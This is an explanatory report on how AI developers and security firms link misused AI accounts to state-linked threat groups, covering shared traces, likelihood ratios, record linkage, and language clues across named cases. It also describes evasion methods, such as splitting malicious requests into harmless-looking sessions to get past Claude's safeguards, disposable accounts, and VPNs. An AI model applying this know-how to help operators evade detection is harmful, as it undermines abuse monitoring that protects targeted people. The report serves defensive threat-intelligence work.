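# How AI companies link user accounts to state-linked threat groups

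## What it means to attribute an AI account

Companies that run large AI models ban accounts that use the models for hacking, propaganda, surveillance or fraud. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) also publish reports on some of what they find, and often say who they believe was responsible, such as a criminal gang, a marketing firm, a hacking group that security researchers already follow, or sometimes a government. Researchers call this judgement attribution. Investigators have to infer who was responsible from traces, and they may identify only a city, a company or a nickname.

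OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a typical case. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts whose users worked in Chinese, drafted phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and debugged malware. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor sector, American universities and think tanks, and organisations tied to groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Two security firms had already published on similar activity, Proofpoint under the label UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity under UTA0388, and OpenAI found that its accounts overlapped with both. Some of the code resembled malware that the firms had described, and at least one ChatGPT account was registered to an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that the operators showed hallmarks "consistent with" work for Chinese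 intelligence, but it did not name a person, employer or agency.

### Five questions inside one

Asking "who did it?" about those accounts runs together at least five questions:

1. Do the accounts belong together? Investigators call a set of accounts or activities that they judge to belong together a cluster, and they can have a cluster without any idea whose it is.
2. Who is the operator, meaning the person or team actually using the accounts?
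3. Which organisation employs or hires the operator?
4. Is this a known threat group, meaning a cluster that some organisation already tracks over time under a name or number?
5. Is there a sponsor, a body that directs the work, pays for it or knowingly benefits from it, and is that body a government?

Investigators do not have to establish these in order. In the phishing case, OpenAI grouped the accounts, matched them to known groups and tentatively linked them to a state, but did not identify the operator or the employer.

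Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, contains the largest set of comparable cases. Anthropic labels most cases with GTG numbers, short for Generative Threat Group. In GTG-54002, investigators tied about 70 fake news sites to a single operator account because all the sites ran on one shared hosting deployment, and they traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Some articles seemed to serve a party with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm which customers had ordered them and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

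GTG-14022, which monitored Chinese dissidents, has a similar gap, and here Anthropic rated its confidence in each step separately. It had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body. It described the clients only as "likely connected" to the state security or propaganda apparatus. A headline that said "China-linked accounts" would omit these differences in confidence.

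Investigators can also know a good deal about the operators without knowing who sponsored them. Anthropic placed the GTG-10007 hackers in the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company. It called the operation espionage and noted that some of the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but it named no agency that had ordered the work. In the GTG-20006 case, Anthropic identified one operator only as a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", but judged the case consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The possible link to the Russian state therefore rests partly on other people's work.

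Operators sometimes say who they work for, but their claims may not help with attribution. The developers of a military drone swarm in GTG-27005 claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other Russian funding bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be a small freelance team, not a state entity; eight of their nine accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. In GTG-17001, which involved an anti-torpedo system, the likely employer was a Chinese defence manufacturer, but Anthropic could not identify which one.

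OpenAI has also declined to attribute accounts where the circumstantial case looked fairly good. The October 2025 report describes a second cluster, whose users wrote in Korean, kept hours that fit the time zones UTC+8 and UTC+9, and worked on themes that the security firm Trellix had tied to attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea. OpenAI agreed that this fits what the security community knows of North Korean hackers, but said it could not independently make an attribution. The most visible difference is that the Chinese-language case included a shared email address, which links an account to a particular phishing campaign, whereas many people write in Korean and work those hours.

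OpenAI's attributions of two operations it exposed in October 2026 stop at still other points. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company traced one campaign to operators who appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific threat actor, though it saw signs of a connection to an organisation known as Politology. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write up their work for unspecified superiors. This is decent evidence that they had an employer, but it does not show who the employer was. OpenAI traced the other campaign to Iran but did not identify the individuals or organisation responsible.

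### What a developer can and cannot see

An AI developer holds two kinds of record about an account. The first is what any online service keeps: the email address and phone number given at registration, the means of payment, the network addresses from which the user connects, and the times of use. Users can disguise much of this. In three Iranian propaganda cases grouped under the number GTG-34001, the operators signed up with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's network address by routing traffic through another computer. But disguises can also create links between accounts. Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN exit point in two of three Chinese police and state-security cases.

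The second kind is the content: prompts, uploaded files and the model's outputs. Few other investigators have anything comparable, because internet hosts and payment companies rarely see operators explain their work. The same Iranian users who had hidden their location named their cities, institutions and roles in conversation, and their documents carried the institutions' branding. Outputs help with attribution when they appear elsewhere. For example, Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched text from Claude word for word.

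Developers see much less of what happens off their platforms. A developer normally has no access to the networks of the people under attack, and it does not see what a user does with code or an article after copying it out. Anthropic says it loses visibility into influence operations once they go live, and then relies on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. OpenAI reported that it could not verify any off-platform activity by one Russian-speaking malware developer. It also found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaigns that Trellix described, though it allowed that the people behind those campaigns might have used ChatGPT while preparing them. Operators' own claims about their results are unreliable evidence. A Turkish company's dashboard for managing fake accounts in Malaysia showed engagement in the millions for one official,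 but the figures came from the company's own tools and Anthropic could not check them.

AI companies can see somewhat more of an attack now that people have begun to use models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In GTG-20006 the operators had Claude run commands on victims' systems, and Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations from planning, reconnaissance and live operations. Anthropic could see the victims' side only where the attack passed through Claude.

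Providers also cannot see everything that happens on their own platforms. Under some business contracts, the provider does not retain the content of requests. Anthropic describes a service that used such an arrangement to hide the requests of life-science researchers in regions Anthropic does not serve. A reseller's account may carry traffic from a dozen unrelated people. Operators also move between models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) pointed out, so each developer may see only part of their work.

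Google is unusual because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins at victims' request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations as well as on Gemini accounts. In one case, Google obtained a script that criminals planned to use against a previously unknown software flaw. It concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the script had textbook-style formatting, many explanatory comments, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google did not believe that the model was Gemini, and it had no account to link to the script. OpenAI and Anthropic tend to have the opposite problem, an account with no known victim. Linking an account to an attack requires a trace that appears in both, such as the email address in the phishing case.

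### Names for groups

Threat-intelligence firms track attackers and sell or publish what they learn. Each firm has its own names for the groups it tracks, and AI developers use those names when they think they have found a match.

| Organisation | Form | Example | What the form conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant (Google) | APT and a number | APT27 | An established group; APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", and the number does not encode a country |
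| Mandiant (Google) | UNC and a number | UNC2814 | An "uncategorised" cluster, not yet part of an established group |
| Microsoft | A word and a weather term | Midnight Blizzard | Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea |
| CrowdStrike | A word and an animal | Cozy Bear | Bear for Russia, Panda for China, Kitten for Iran, Chollima (a mythical winged horse) for North Korea, Spider for criminals |
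| Proofpoint | UNK and a word | UNK_DROPPITCH | A provisional label |
| Volexity | UTA and a number | UTA0388 | A provisional label |
| Anthropic | GTG and five digits | GTG-20006 | An internal label for an actor abusing AI |

Most researchers treat Midnight Blizzard, Cozy Bear and APT29 as names for one group. The first two, from Microsoft and CrowdStrike respectively, include a judgement about the group's country, so anyone who uses them repeats that judgement, perhaps without meaning to. A provisional label such as UTA0388 doesn't indicate a country, although the firm that assigned it may well discuss a likely one in the accompanying text.

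Two names for "the same group" may cover different sets of activity. Suppose some hackers send three waves of phishing emails and break into two networks. A firm that filters email catches all three waves and gives them a name. A firm that investigates break-ins finds the two networks and the third wave, and gives those another name. Both clusters are sound, and because they have one event in common, people start to list the two names as aliases. An AI developer that matches an account to the third wave can say that it overlaps with both clusters. It cannot say that its user broke into the networks, and the two clusters might turn out to be the work of separate teams that share a mailing tool. OpenAI's word in the phishing case, "overlapped", is therefore better than "was". Firms also differ in how much similarity they require before they merge two clusters, and they revise their groupings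 at different times. In 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike began publishing a table that matches their names for groups. The table helps readers translate between the names, but matched names may still cover different activity.

Developers run into the same problem with each other. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". Anthropic later exposed another operation, and OpenAI connected the two to one actor only after reading Anthropic's published account.

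Anthropic defines its GTG numbers as internal designators and gives the digits no meaning in that definition. In the September 2026 report, however, numbers starting with 1 go with China, 2 with Russia and 3 with Iran. Those starting with 5 or 8 are a mixture that includes a French agency, a Kenyan marketer and an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The exceptions to this pattern are GTG-04001, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and two groups of Russian-speaking criminals whose numbers start with 5. Where the pattern holds, the first digit seems to follow the country of origin rather than state sponsorship, since GTG-27005 is the freelance drone team and GTG-15001 is a Chinese studio that ran deceptive dating apps.

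A single GTG number does not always refer to a single group. GTG-34001 covers three operations for three separate Iranian institutions, and GTG-24015 covers four accounts whose users produced material for different Russian state outlets. Some of these numbers are closer to case files than to threat groups as Mandiant or Microsoft would define them.

### Public reporting since 2024

The companies' totals are hard to compare because OpenAI counts networks or operations, while Anthropic presents cases chosen as the most notable and novel rather than as typical misuse. The totals reflect how much the companies have published and are a weak guide to how much state-linked use there is.

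OpenAI began public threat reporting in February 2024 with a joint disclosure with Microsoft. By October of that year, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) put the total since January at more than 20 operations and deceptive networks. Anthropic published its first threat report, which included a commercial influence network, in March 2025 and others in August and November. The November report documented a suspected state-sponsored hacking campaign. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), had 10 cases, and by October 2025 the company's total since February 2024 had passed 40 networks.

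OpenAI published another collection of case studies in February 2026, then several narrower reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, covered two clusters that probably originated in China, and in August OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered one cluster. Google's threat team reported on AI misuse in February and May. Anthropic's September report was much broader. It included nine cases on influence, six on conventional weapons and five on biology, as well as cases on hacking, surveillance, fraud and model copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on 8 October and covered the Russian and Iranian campaigns, which the company named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

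## Linking accounts through infrastructure and technical traces

An investigation into a misused AI account usually begins with little evidence, perhaps one account flagged by a filter, or a tip about a hacking group that might be a customer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its full investigative procedure, but their case studies, and those of the security firms whose work they draw on, fit a common pattern. Investigators look for other accounts that share traces with the first lead, consider whether each shared trace could be a coincidence, and compare the remaining traces with those of groups that they or others already track.

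### From a first lead to a cluster

Some leads come from the developer's own systems. In May 2026 a filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. Other leads come from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, tipped off Anthropic about GTG-04001, the operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's tip about a repeat offender in Kenya led to GTG-54004. In May 2024 a source told OpenAI that the source's security team had seen a hacking group called SweetSpecter sending malicious attachments to OpenAI employees. A good tip includes indicators, which are traces such as an email address or a server's network address that the developer can look up in its own records.

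The next step, which security researchers call pivoting, is to take one trace and look for everything else that has it. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, an account of Chinese espionage against Taiwan's semiconductor industry, gives an example. Proofpoint had found two servers from which UNK_DropPitch, one of the two groups in OpenAI's phishing case, controlled software on victims' computers. Both had reverse DNS names (labels attached to numerical network addresses) that began with "elliot-alderson", after the hacker in the television series *Mr. Robot*. The group had used similar names in email addresses. Proofpoint searched for the pattern and found seven more servers. Several of these also controlled malware in the group's June 2025 campaigns against American universities and think tanks, which is better evidence than the name, because unrelated fans of the series could choose the same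 name for their servers.

A search like this also returns coincidences, so investigators have to consider who else could have left the same trace. One of the seven servers presented a TLS certificate, a file that identifies a server and helps to encrypt its traffic. Researchers had seen this certificate on servers for several malware families that Chinese state-sponsored groups use. Proofpoint could not determine whether the certificate came with malware that several groups share or from a common supplier of servers, and drew no conclusion about whether UNK_DropPitch was one of those groups. Two of the servers ran SoftEther, a free VPN program, but so many Chinese groups use it that it hardly helps to tell them apart.

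Proofpoint tracks UNK_FistBump, a cluster that sent fake job applications to Taiwanese chip companies, separately from TA415, a Chinese state-sponsored group also known as APT41, despite strong similarities. UNK_FistBump used Voldemort, a custom backdoor (a program that gives an attacker remote access) that Proofpoint had previously seen only from TA415. TA415 had also targeted the same industry from hijacked Taiwanese university email accounts. But UNK_FistBump loaded some of its malware with a simpler form of encryption than TA415 normally uses, and it sent traffic directly to an IP address, while TA415 usually hides behind the internet company Cloudflare. Proofpoint also knew that Chinese groups often share custom tools. In an Iranian case, a cluster Proofpoint calls UNK_SmudgedSerpent resembled three known groups, and the overlaps prevented Proofpoint from attributing it with high confidence.

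When developers find that a cluster of accounts matches published indicators for a known group, they give the accounts that group's name, and readers will assume that whatever they already believe about the group and its sponsor applies to the accounts. A mistaken match therefore does more damage than adding a wrong account to the cluster. Investigators probably repeat the whole process several times, because each account they add gives them new traces to search for.

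### Which traces are worth most

A trace is good evidence of a common operator if few people have it and they can't easily pass it on. A payment card number meets only the first condition, because it is unique but a thief can sell it to ten buyers. The table ranks traces roughly from strongest to weakest. No developer has published this ranking. It is a judgement, and the circumstances of a case can easily change it.

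| Shared trace | Why unrelated operators seldom share it | How they may come to share it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Registration email | Using the mailbox normally requires its password | Sellers hand over mailboxes along with accounts |
| Server that the operator administers | Changing what it does requires a login | Hosting companies rent an old address to a new customer; one agency runs sites for many clients |
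| Long private instruction file | Two people are very unlikely to write the same thousand words | Colleagues copy it, or someone sells or publishes it |
| Unpublished code | Structure, names and mistakes rarely coincide | Groups share tools; a model may give similar code to people who make similar requests |
| Payment card | Each number is unique | Thieves sell cards; a reseller pays for many customers |
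| Device | Hardware, browser and settings form a fairly distinctive combination | Offices buy identical machines; some software fakes the combination |
| Phone number | One subscriber holds it at a time | Rental services pass it from customer to customer |
| VPN exit | Very little prevents it | Thousands of customers can use one exit at once |

Dates matter for most of these traces. If one person used a rented server in April and another used it in September, the shared IP address may show only that they chose the same hosting company. Proofpoint therefore noted that the suspicious certificate and the VPN software were on the servers at the same time as the other traces.

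Instruction files are a fairly new kind of trace. People who use models as agents often load standing instructions into every session, and Anthropic found influence operations that reused such files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The accounts in GTG-84006 shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but their users worked on the same agent platform, which they called Viktor, and every workspace contained the same playbook. Investigators found that at least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political front of the exiled opposition group MEK, and Anthropic linked the activity to both organisations. A search limited to network addresses and payment details would probably have missed the connection.

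Code can connect accounts in a similar way. One person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news (GTG-54006). A custom program, "fake_news_3.py", used the accounts to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic listed both the scripts and the output format as indicators. The Russian-speaking developer of a malware campaign that OpenAI named ScopeCreep was more careful. According to RedGem's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian and Chinese Hacker Groups*, the developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation, to make one small improvement to the malware. Searching for a repeated email address would not link these accounts, but investigators can follow the code, because each conversation has to start from roughly what the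 last one produced.

Weaker traces can also link accounts when several appear together. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes Chinese AI companies that used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic saw shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing across accounts in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek. Many unrelated customers are active at the same time and some share a card, but far fewer do both while sending similar requests.

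### How much a shared trace adds

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, puts numbers on this. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of something mean a probability of 3 in 4, or 75%. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that two accounts share the trace if they have the same operator, divided by the probability that they share it if they have different operators. A ratio of 1 means the trace is useless, and a large ratio means it is strong evidence for a common operator.

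In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI company has one suspicious account and 10 million others, ten of which belong to the same operator. The odds that a randomly chosen account from the 10 million belongs to this operator are therefore about 1 to 1,000,000. About 60% of the operator's other accounts connect through the same VPN exit as the suspicious one, compared with 2% of unrelated accounts, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 30. Half of the operator's other accounts contain the same long private prompt as the suspicious one, compared with one in 100,000 unrelated accounts, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.00001 = 50,000.

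| Shared trace | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of same operator | Operator's accounts found | Unrelated accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN exit | 30 | 30 to 1,000,000 | About 0.003% | 6 | 200,000 |
| Long private prompt | 50,000 | 50,000 to 1,000,000 | About 5% | 5 | 100 |
| Both, if independent | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 to 1,000,000 | 60% | 3 | 2 |

The last two columns show why the probabilities are so low. The prompt is extremely rare among unrelated accounts, but there are 10 million of them, so a search for it still finds 100 by chance and only five that belong to the operator. The VPN exit is almost useless alone, but combining it with the prompt rules out 98 of those 100 chance matches. Two of the five accounts that remain still belong to somebody else.

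The starting odds matter a great deal. Suppose that filters have already flagged 10,000 accounts for work on malware, and that all ten of the operator's accounts are among them. If the investigator searches only the flagged accounts, the odds start at about 1 to 1,000, and the prompt alone raises them to 50 to 1, or 98%. The same trace that was poor evidence in a search of every customer is now very good evidence. (This assumes that the prompt is no more common among other malware developers than among customers in general, which may well be false.)

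Investigators can validly multiply the ratios only if, among accounts with different operators, sharing one trace does not make sharing the other more likely. People who copy prompts from each other may also copy habits. Anthropic found one influence operator who was building a course to teach the workflow. If such a course supplied the prompt and recommended a VPN, perhaps 30% of the unrelated accounts with the prompt would also use the same VPN exit. The VPN's likelihood ratio would then fall from 30 to 2, and the two traces together would give a probability of about 9% instead of 60%. Investigators also can't count a trace as confirmation if they used it to find the account.

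A missing trace is evidence against a link, but often weak evidence. In the example, 40% of the operator's accounts and 98% of unrelated accounts use some other VPN exit, so a different exit multiplies the odds of a link by 0.4 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.41. That reduction is small compared with a ratio of 50,000, and it is smaller still if the operator changes exits often.

A developer can estimate half of each likelihood ratio by counting how many of its customers use a given exit or card. The other half, how often accounts run by the same operator share a trace, is harder to estimate. The developer needs cases where it already knows the operator, and it is more likely to have solved those where the operator was careless.

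### Record linkage

Statisticians had to solve much the same problem long before AI companies did. A health service, for example, might hold two files with similar names, the same birth date and different addresses, and need to know whether they describe one patient. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's national statistical office, gave the standard treatment.

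They compare two records field by field. For each field, *m* is the probability that the records agree if they belong to one person, and *u* is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement on a surname like Smith has a high *u* and so counts for less than agreement on an unusual surname. The fraction *m/u* is a likelihood ratio. Practitioners usually take its logarithm, so that they can add weights instead of multiplying ratios:

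- weight if the field agrees: log₂(*m/u*)
- weight if it disagrees: log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*))

In the invented example, the shared VPN exit has a weight of 4.9 and the shared prompt 15.6, for a total of 20.5. Overcoming odds of a million to one against a common operator takes 19.9, so the total is just enough to make a common operator more likely than not. If the accounts had used different VPN exits, the weight for that evidence would have been −1.3.

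Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. Pairs that score above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a person reviews the rest. The thresholds depend on how many false links and missed links an organisation will accept. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any given error rates, their rule leaves the fewest cases for manual review. An AI developer might reasonably set different thresholds for different actions, such as a low one for watching an account and a much higher one for telling the public that it belongs to a hacking group.

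Account linking is harder than matching patient files in at least one way, because operators try to look like several people and patients usually don't. Operators can also change their behaviour once they learn what gave them away, so a weight that a developer estimates from last year's cases may be wrong this year.

AI developers do not publish their scoring, if they use formal scores at all. Anthropic mentions tools for identifying coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts in its February announcement, but gives no link scores, thresholds or error rates there or in its September 2026 report. OpenAI gives none for the phishing case either. Developers have an obvious reason to keep the weights secret, since operators would read them. That reason applies less to error rates, and without them outsiders have to guess how rare each trace is and trust that the investigators checked.

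### The phishing accounts and GOVERSHELL

OpenAI linked Chinese-language phishing accounts to two known hacking groups, and this link is unusually easy to check because security firms have published a good deal about the groups' activity.

The ChatGPT users wrote short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from academic, industry or conference personas, often adjusting the tone or adding the name of an institution. They also developed tools, mainly in the programming language Go and in PowerShell, the scripting system built into Windows. Over several sessions, OpenAI saw them work towards a simple program that would let a server send commands to an infected computer. They looked into using the Chinese model DeepSeek to collect targets' addresses and write to them automatically, though OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead.

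Proofpoint had seen emails that UNK_DropPitch sent in April and May 2025 to analysts at large investment banks who covered Taiwanese semiconductors. The group pretended to be an investment firm that wanted to collaborate, and the link in one email led to a simple backdoor that Proofpoint named HealthKick. Volexity, the other security firm, tracked UTA0388, which posed in its emails as senior researchers at organisations that did not exist. The Hacker News' *From HealthKick to GOVERSHELL* (2025) reports Volexity's finding that these emails delivered a Go backdoor called GOVERSHELL, which Volexity regards as the successor to HealthKick and which went through several versions between April and September.

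The best single piece of evidence is the registration email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. If the same people controlled the mailbox throughout, it ties a ChatGPT account to a particular campaign without relying on style or motive. But senders can forge an address, so the link depends on whoever received the phishing emails having checked that they really came from that mailbox. Somebody could also have bought the mailbox or the ChatGPT account. Proofpoint published two addresses from which UNK_DropPitch delivered malware, one at Proton Mail and one at Outlook, but OpenAI did not say which address it had matched or who had reported it. OpenAI also did not claim such a match for the other accounts.

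OpenAI found that "implementation details" in some of the Go work overlapped with published descriptions of GOVERSHELL or HealthKick, but it did not list them, which makes the code evidence harder to assess. The broad features do match. The ChatGPT users wanted encrypted messages between a client and a server, PowerShell commands sent over a WebSocket (a connection that stays open in both directions), and regular check-ins with the server. The Hacker News describes a GOVERSHELL version from July that used a WebSocket and ran PowerShell commands, and one from September that checked in at random intervals. But many remote-control programs, including some legitimate ones, do these things. HealthKick is also a weaker match than GOVERSHELL because Volexity describes it as written in C++, so Go code could share its design but not its source code.

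Small oddities would be more convincing. HealthKick imitates ordinary encrypted web traffic by putting a standard header in front of each message. Proofpoint found that HealthKick could read commands properly only if the header appeared twice, but could not tell whether this was a mistake. If one of the ChatGPT users had debugged code with the same double header, the likelihood ratio would be very high, since few programmers would do this independently. HealthKick's encryption key, "mysecretkey", would be much weaker evidence because thousands of people type placeholders like it. OpenAI noticed that the ChatGPT users also relied on a simple fixed key, but this shortcut is so common that the similarity adds little.

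The phishing emails also match only loosely, because anyone using a language model carelessly could make the same kinds of mistakes. The users OpenAI described left implausible contact details in their signature blocks. Volexity noticed invented personas and incoherent messages, and judged with medium confidence that UTA0388 had generated and sent some emails automatically, with little or no human checking.

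OpenAI named two groups, so it also matters whether they are connected. OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025) reproduces a list of indicators for Volexity's report of the same name. Three of the ten IP addresses on that list, and the domain www.twmoc.info, also appear on Proofpoint's list for UNK_DropPitch. The domain is stronger evidence of a connection, because a registrant normally controls a domain until the registration ends, whereas a hosting company can rent an address to someone new within days. A fourth address on the Volexity list is one number away from the address of an "elliot-alderson" server, which might mean only that both customers used the same hosting company. Volexity published after Proofpoint and may have started some searches from Proofpoint's indicators, so the two companies may not have found the shared entries independently.

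Together, this evidence makes a good case that at least one ChatGPT account belonged to people involved in the phishing campaigns, and a weaker case for the rest of the cluster. OpenAI does not explain how it connected the accounts to each other, and each connection adds uncertainty. To use invented figures again, if there is a 90% chance that the first account belongs to the phishing group, and then an 80% chance that a second account has the same operator as the first, the chance that both are true is 72%.

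### What a link connects

Even a certain link may connect something other than the person using the account. The fake news sites in GTG-54002, for example, looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented reporters and a matching X account for each, but someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. A single installation served the whole network, which revealed that the sites were connected, and Anthropic published the installation's identifier so that other companies could search for it.

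A shared deployment is much stronger evidence of a common operator than a shared server address. Cheap hosting often puts hundreds of unrelated websites at one address, but normally only their administrator can place them all in one deployment. The timing of articles and account creation also fitted a single operator. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and most of the 250 or so accounts that commented on the articles dated from June and July. This evidence helps to identify whoever ran the sites, in this case the agency LKM Company, but it can't identify the agency's customers, because an agency would use one deployment whether it had one client or 20.

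In GTG-34007, Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two Iranian surveillance units. The units shared no code or staff, but were linked because both built software for a customer's central case-management system, Arman. A person's file in Arman included their beliefs, social media accounts and criminal record. Accounts that work on the same private system probably serve the same customer, but they can belong to separate teams, as they did here.

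GTG-30006 also involved 16 units, but here Anthropic concluded that one Iranian threat actor was behind all of them. Anthropic calls them "single-operator organizations", which appear to be units in its account system with one user each, not companies. The actor used free Claude accounts in these units to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran, often disguised as tools for evading censorship. The actor broke the work into web-development tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

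Linking the accounts helped investigators recognize malicious work as well as decide whom to ban. On its own, a fake antivirus login page might be a student's exercise, and a program that records keystrokes might be for security research. Both look much more suspicious when the same actor is also writing a program to steal passwords from Chrome and a page that sends malicious files only to visitors in Iran.

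Anthropic does not explain which traces connected the 16 organisations. Its published indicators include files left on infected computers, patterns of network traffic and details of the Telegram accounts that controlled the malware. A Telegram bot could be an excellent link because controlling it requires a secret token. If the same token appeared in code from two accounts, the same operator or close collaborators most likely ran both, unless the token had leaked. But this is a guess at the method, and outsiders cannot tell whether investigators tied each of the 16 directly to the others or connected some only through a chain of shared traces.

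Linking accounts in chains can make a cluster much too large. When Anthropic banned the first pool of fraudulent accounts it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three companies were buying access through the same proxy services. An investigator who assumed that all the accounts in the pool had the same operator would have merged three competitors into one. Anthropic could separate them only with evidence from the requests, such as the fixed prompt that Alibaba's system inserted to make Claude write out its reasoning.

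## Language, working hours and choice of targets

Investigators can often group accounts by shared servers, code or email addresses without knowing where the users are or whom they work for. They then turn to less conclusive evidence: the language people write in, the hours they work and the targets they choose. Each clue fits many people, so its value depends on how much better it fits the suspects than everyone else (its likelihood ratio, in Bayesian terms).

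### Language

Most widely spoken languages are used in more than one country, so investigators look for clues more specific than the use of Chinese or Russian, such as a script, a dialect, professional jargon, or a mistake carried over from another language.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a simple example, which OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook". The users of a few ChatGPT accounts drafted emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong company, inviting American state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. The drafts resembled the way foreign intelligence services approach possible recruits. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. They also connected through VPNs and were mostly active during mainland business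 hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China.

The script is nearly all the evidence against Hong Kong here, because Hong Kong and the mainland share a time zone and keep similar office hours. Simplified characters make Hong Kong less likely but don't rule it out, since many people who grew up in the mainland work there. Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia also use Simplified characters. The script isn't evidence of whether the users worked for a government, either. OpenAI based its inference of a "possible intention" to recruit on the fake company and the interest in geopolitics, and it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

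Translation mistakes can give more specific clues. In a case that OpenAI published on 25 August 2026, operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian for comments promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. Most of the comments were in English, and the operators told the model to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. But one article on the institute's website, not generated by OpenAI's models, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans called their coalition of social democrats, liberals and greens the traffic-light coalition, after the party colours. An English or German speaker would almost never write "Svetofor coalition", so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language.

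OpenAI pointed out that several Slavic languages have the word. The spelling may narrow down the language, since Ukrainian has *svitlofor* and Bulgarian has *svetofar*, but Uzbek and Azerbaijani borrowed the Russian word unchanged, and many millions of people outside Russia speak Russian. The operators may also not have written the article themselves. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, so a stranger may have written the Russian original. The mistake is good evidence that someone involved worked from Russian text, but much weaker evidence of which country they were in. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

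### What AI translation hides

Mistakes like this are becoming rarer in text that operators translate with a good model. The clearest case is GTG-14010, a Chinese-language user whom Anthropic found trying to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The user knew no Arabic. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the dialect and military terms. A recipient in Syria would have had little reason to suspect from the language that the sender was Chinese.

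Anthropic could still see that the user was writing in Chinese, because the user had to give instructions in a language they knew and wanted results in a language they could read. Similarly, in the Burke case, one operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity. Before AI translation, social media companies and careful outside readers had roughly the same language evidence. Now the best evidence is in the prompts, which normally only the AI developer can see, so outsiders have to trust the developer's description.

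The language of prompts can also be misleading. In an operation that OpenAI called "No Bell", which placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites, the user mostly prompted in English. Russian appeared in instructions and edits that the user pasted in and attributed to a manager. An investigator who counted only the main language of the prompts would have missed the Russian. A cautious operator could also translate every prompt with a different tool before entering it, although this is tedious and the manager's notes would need translating too.

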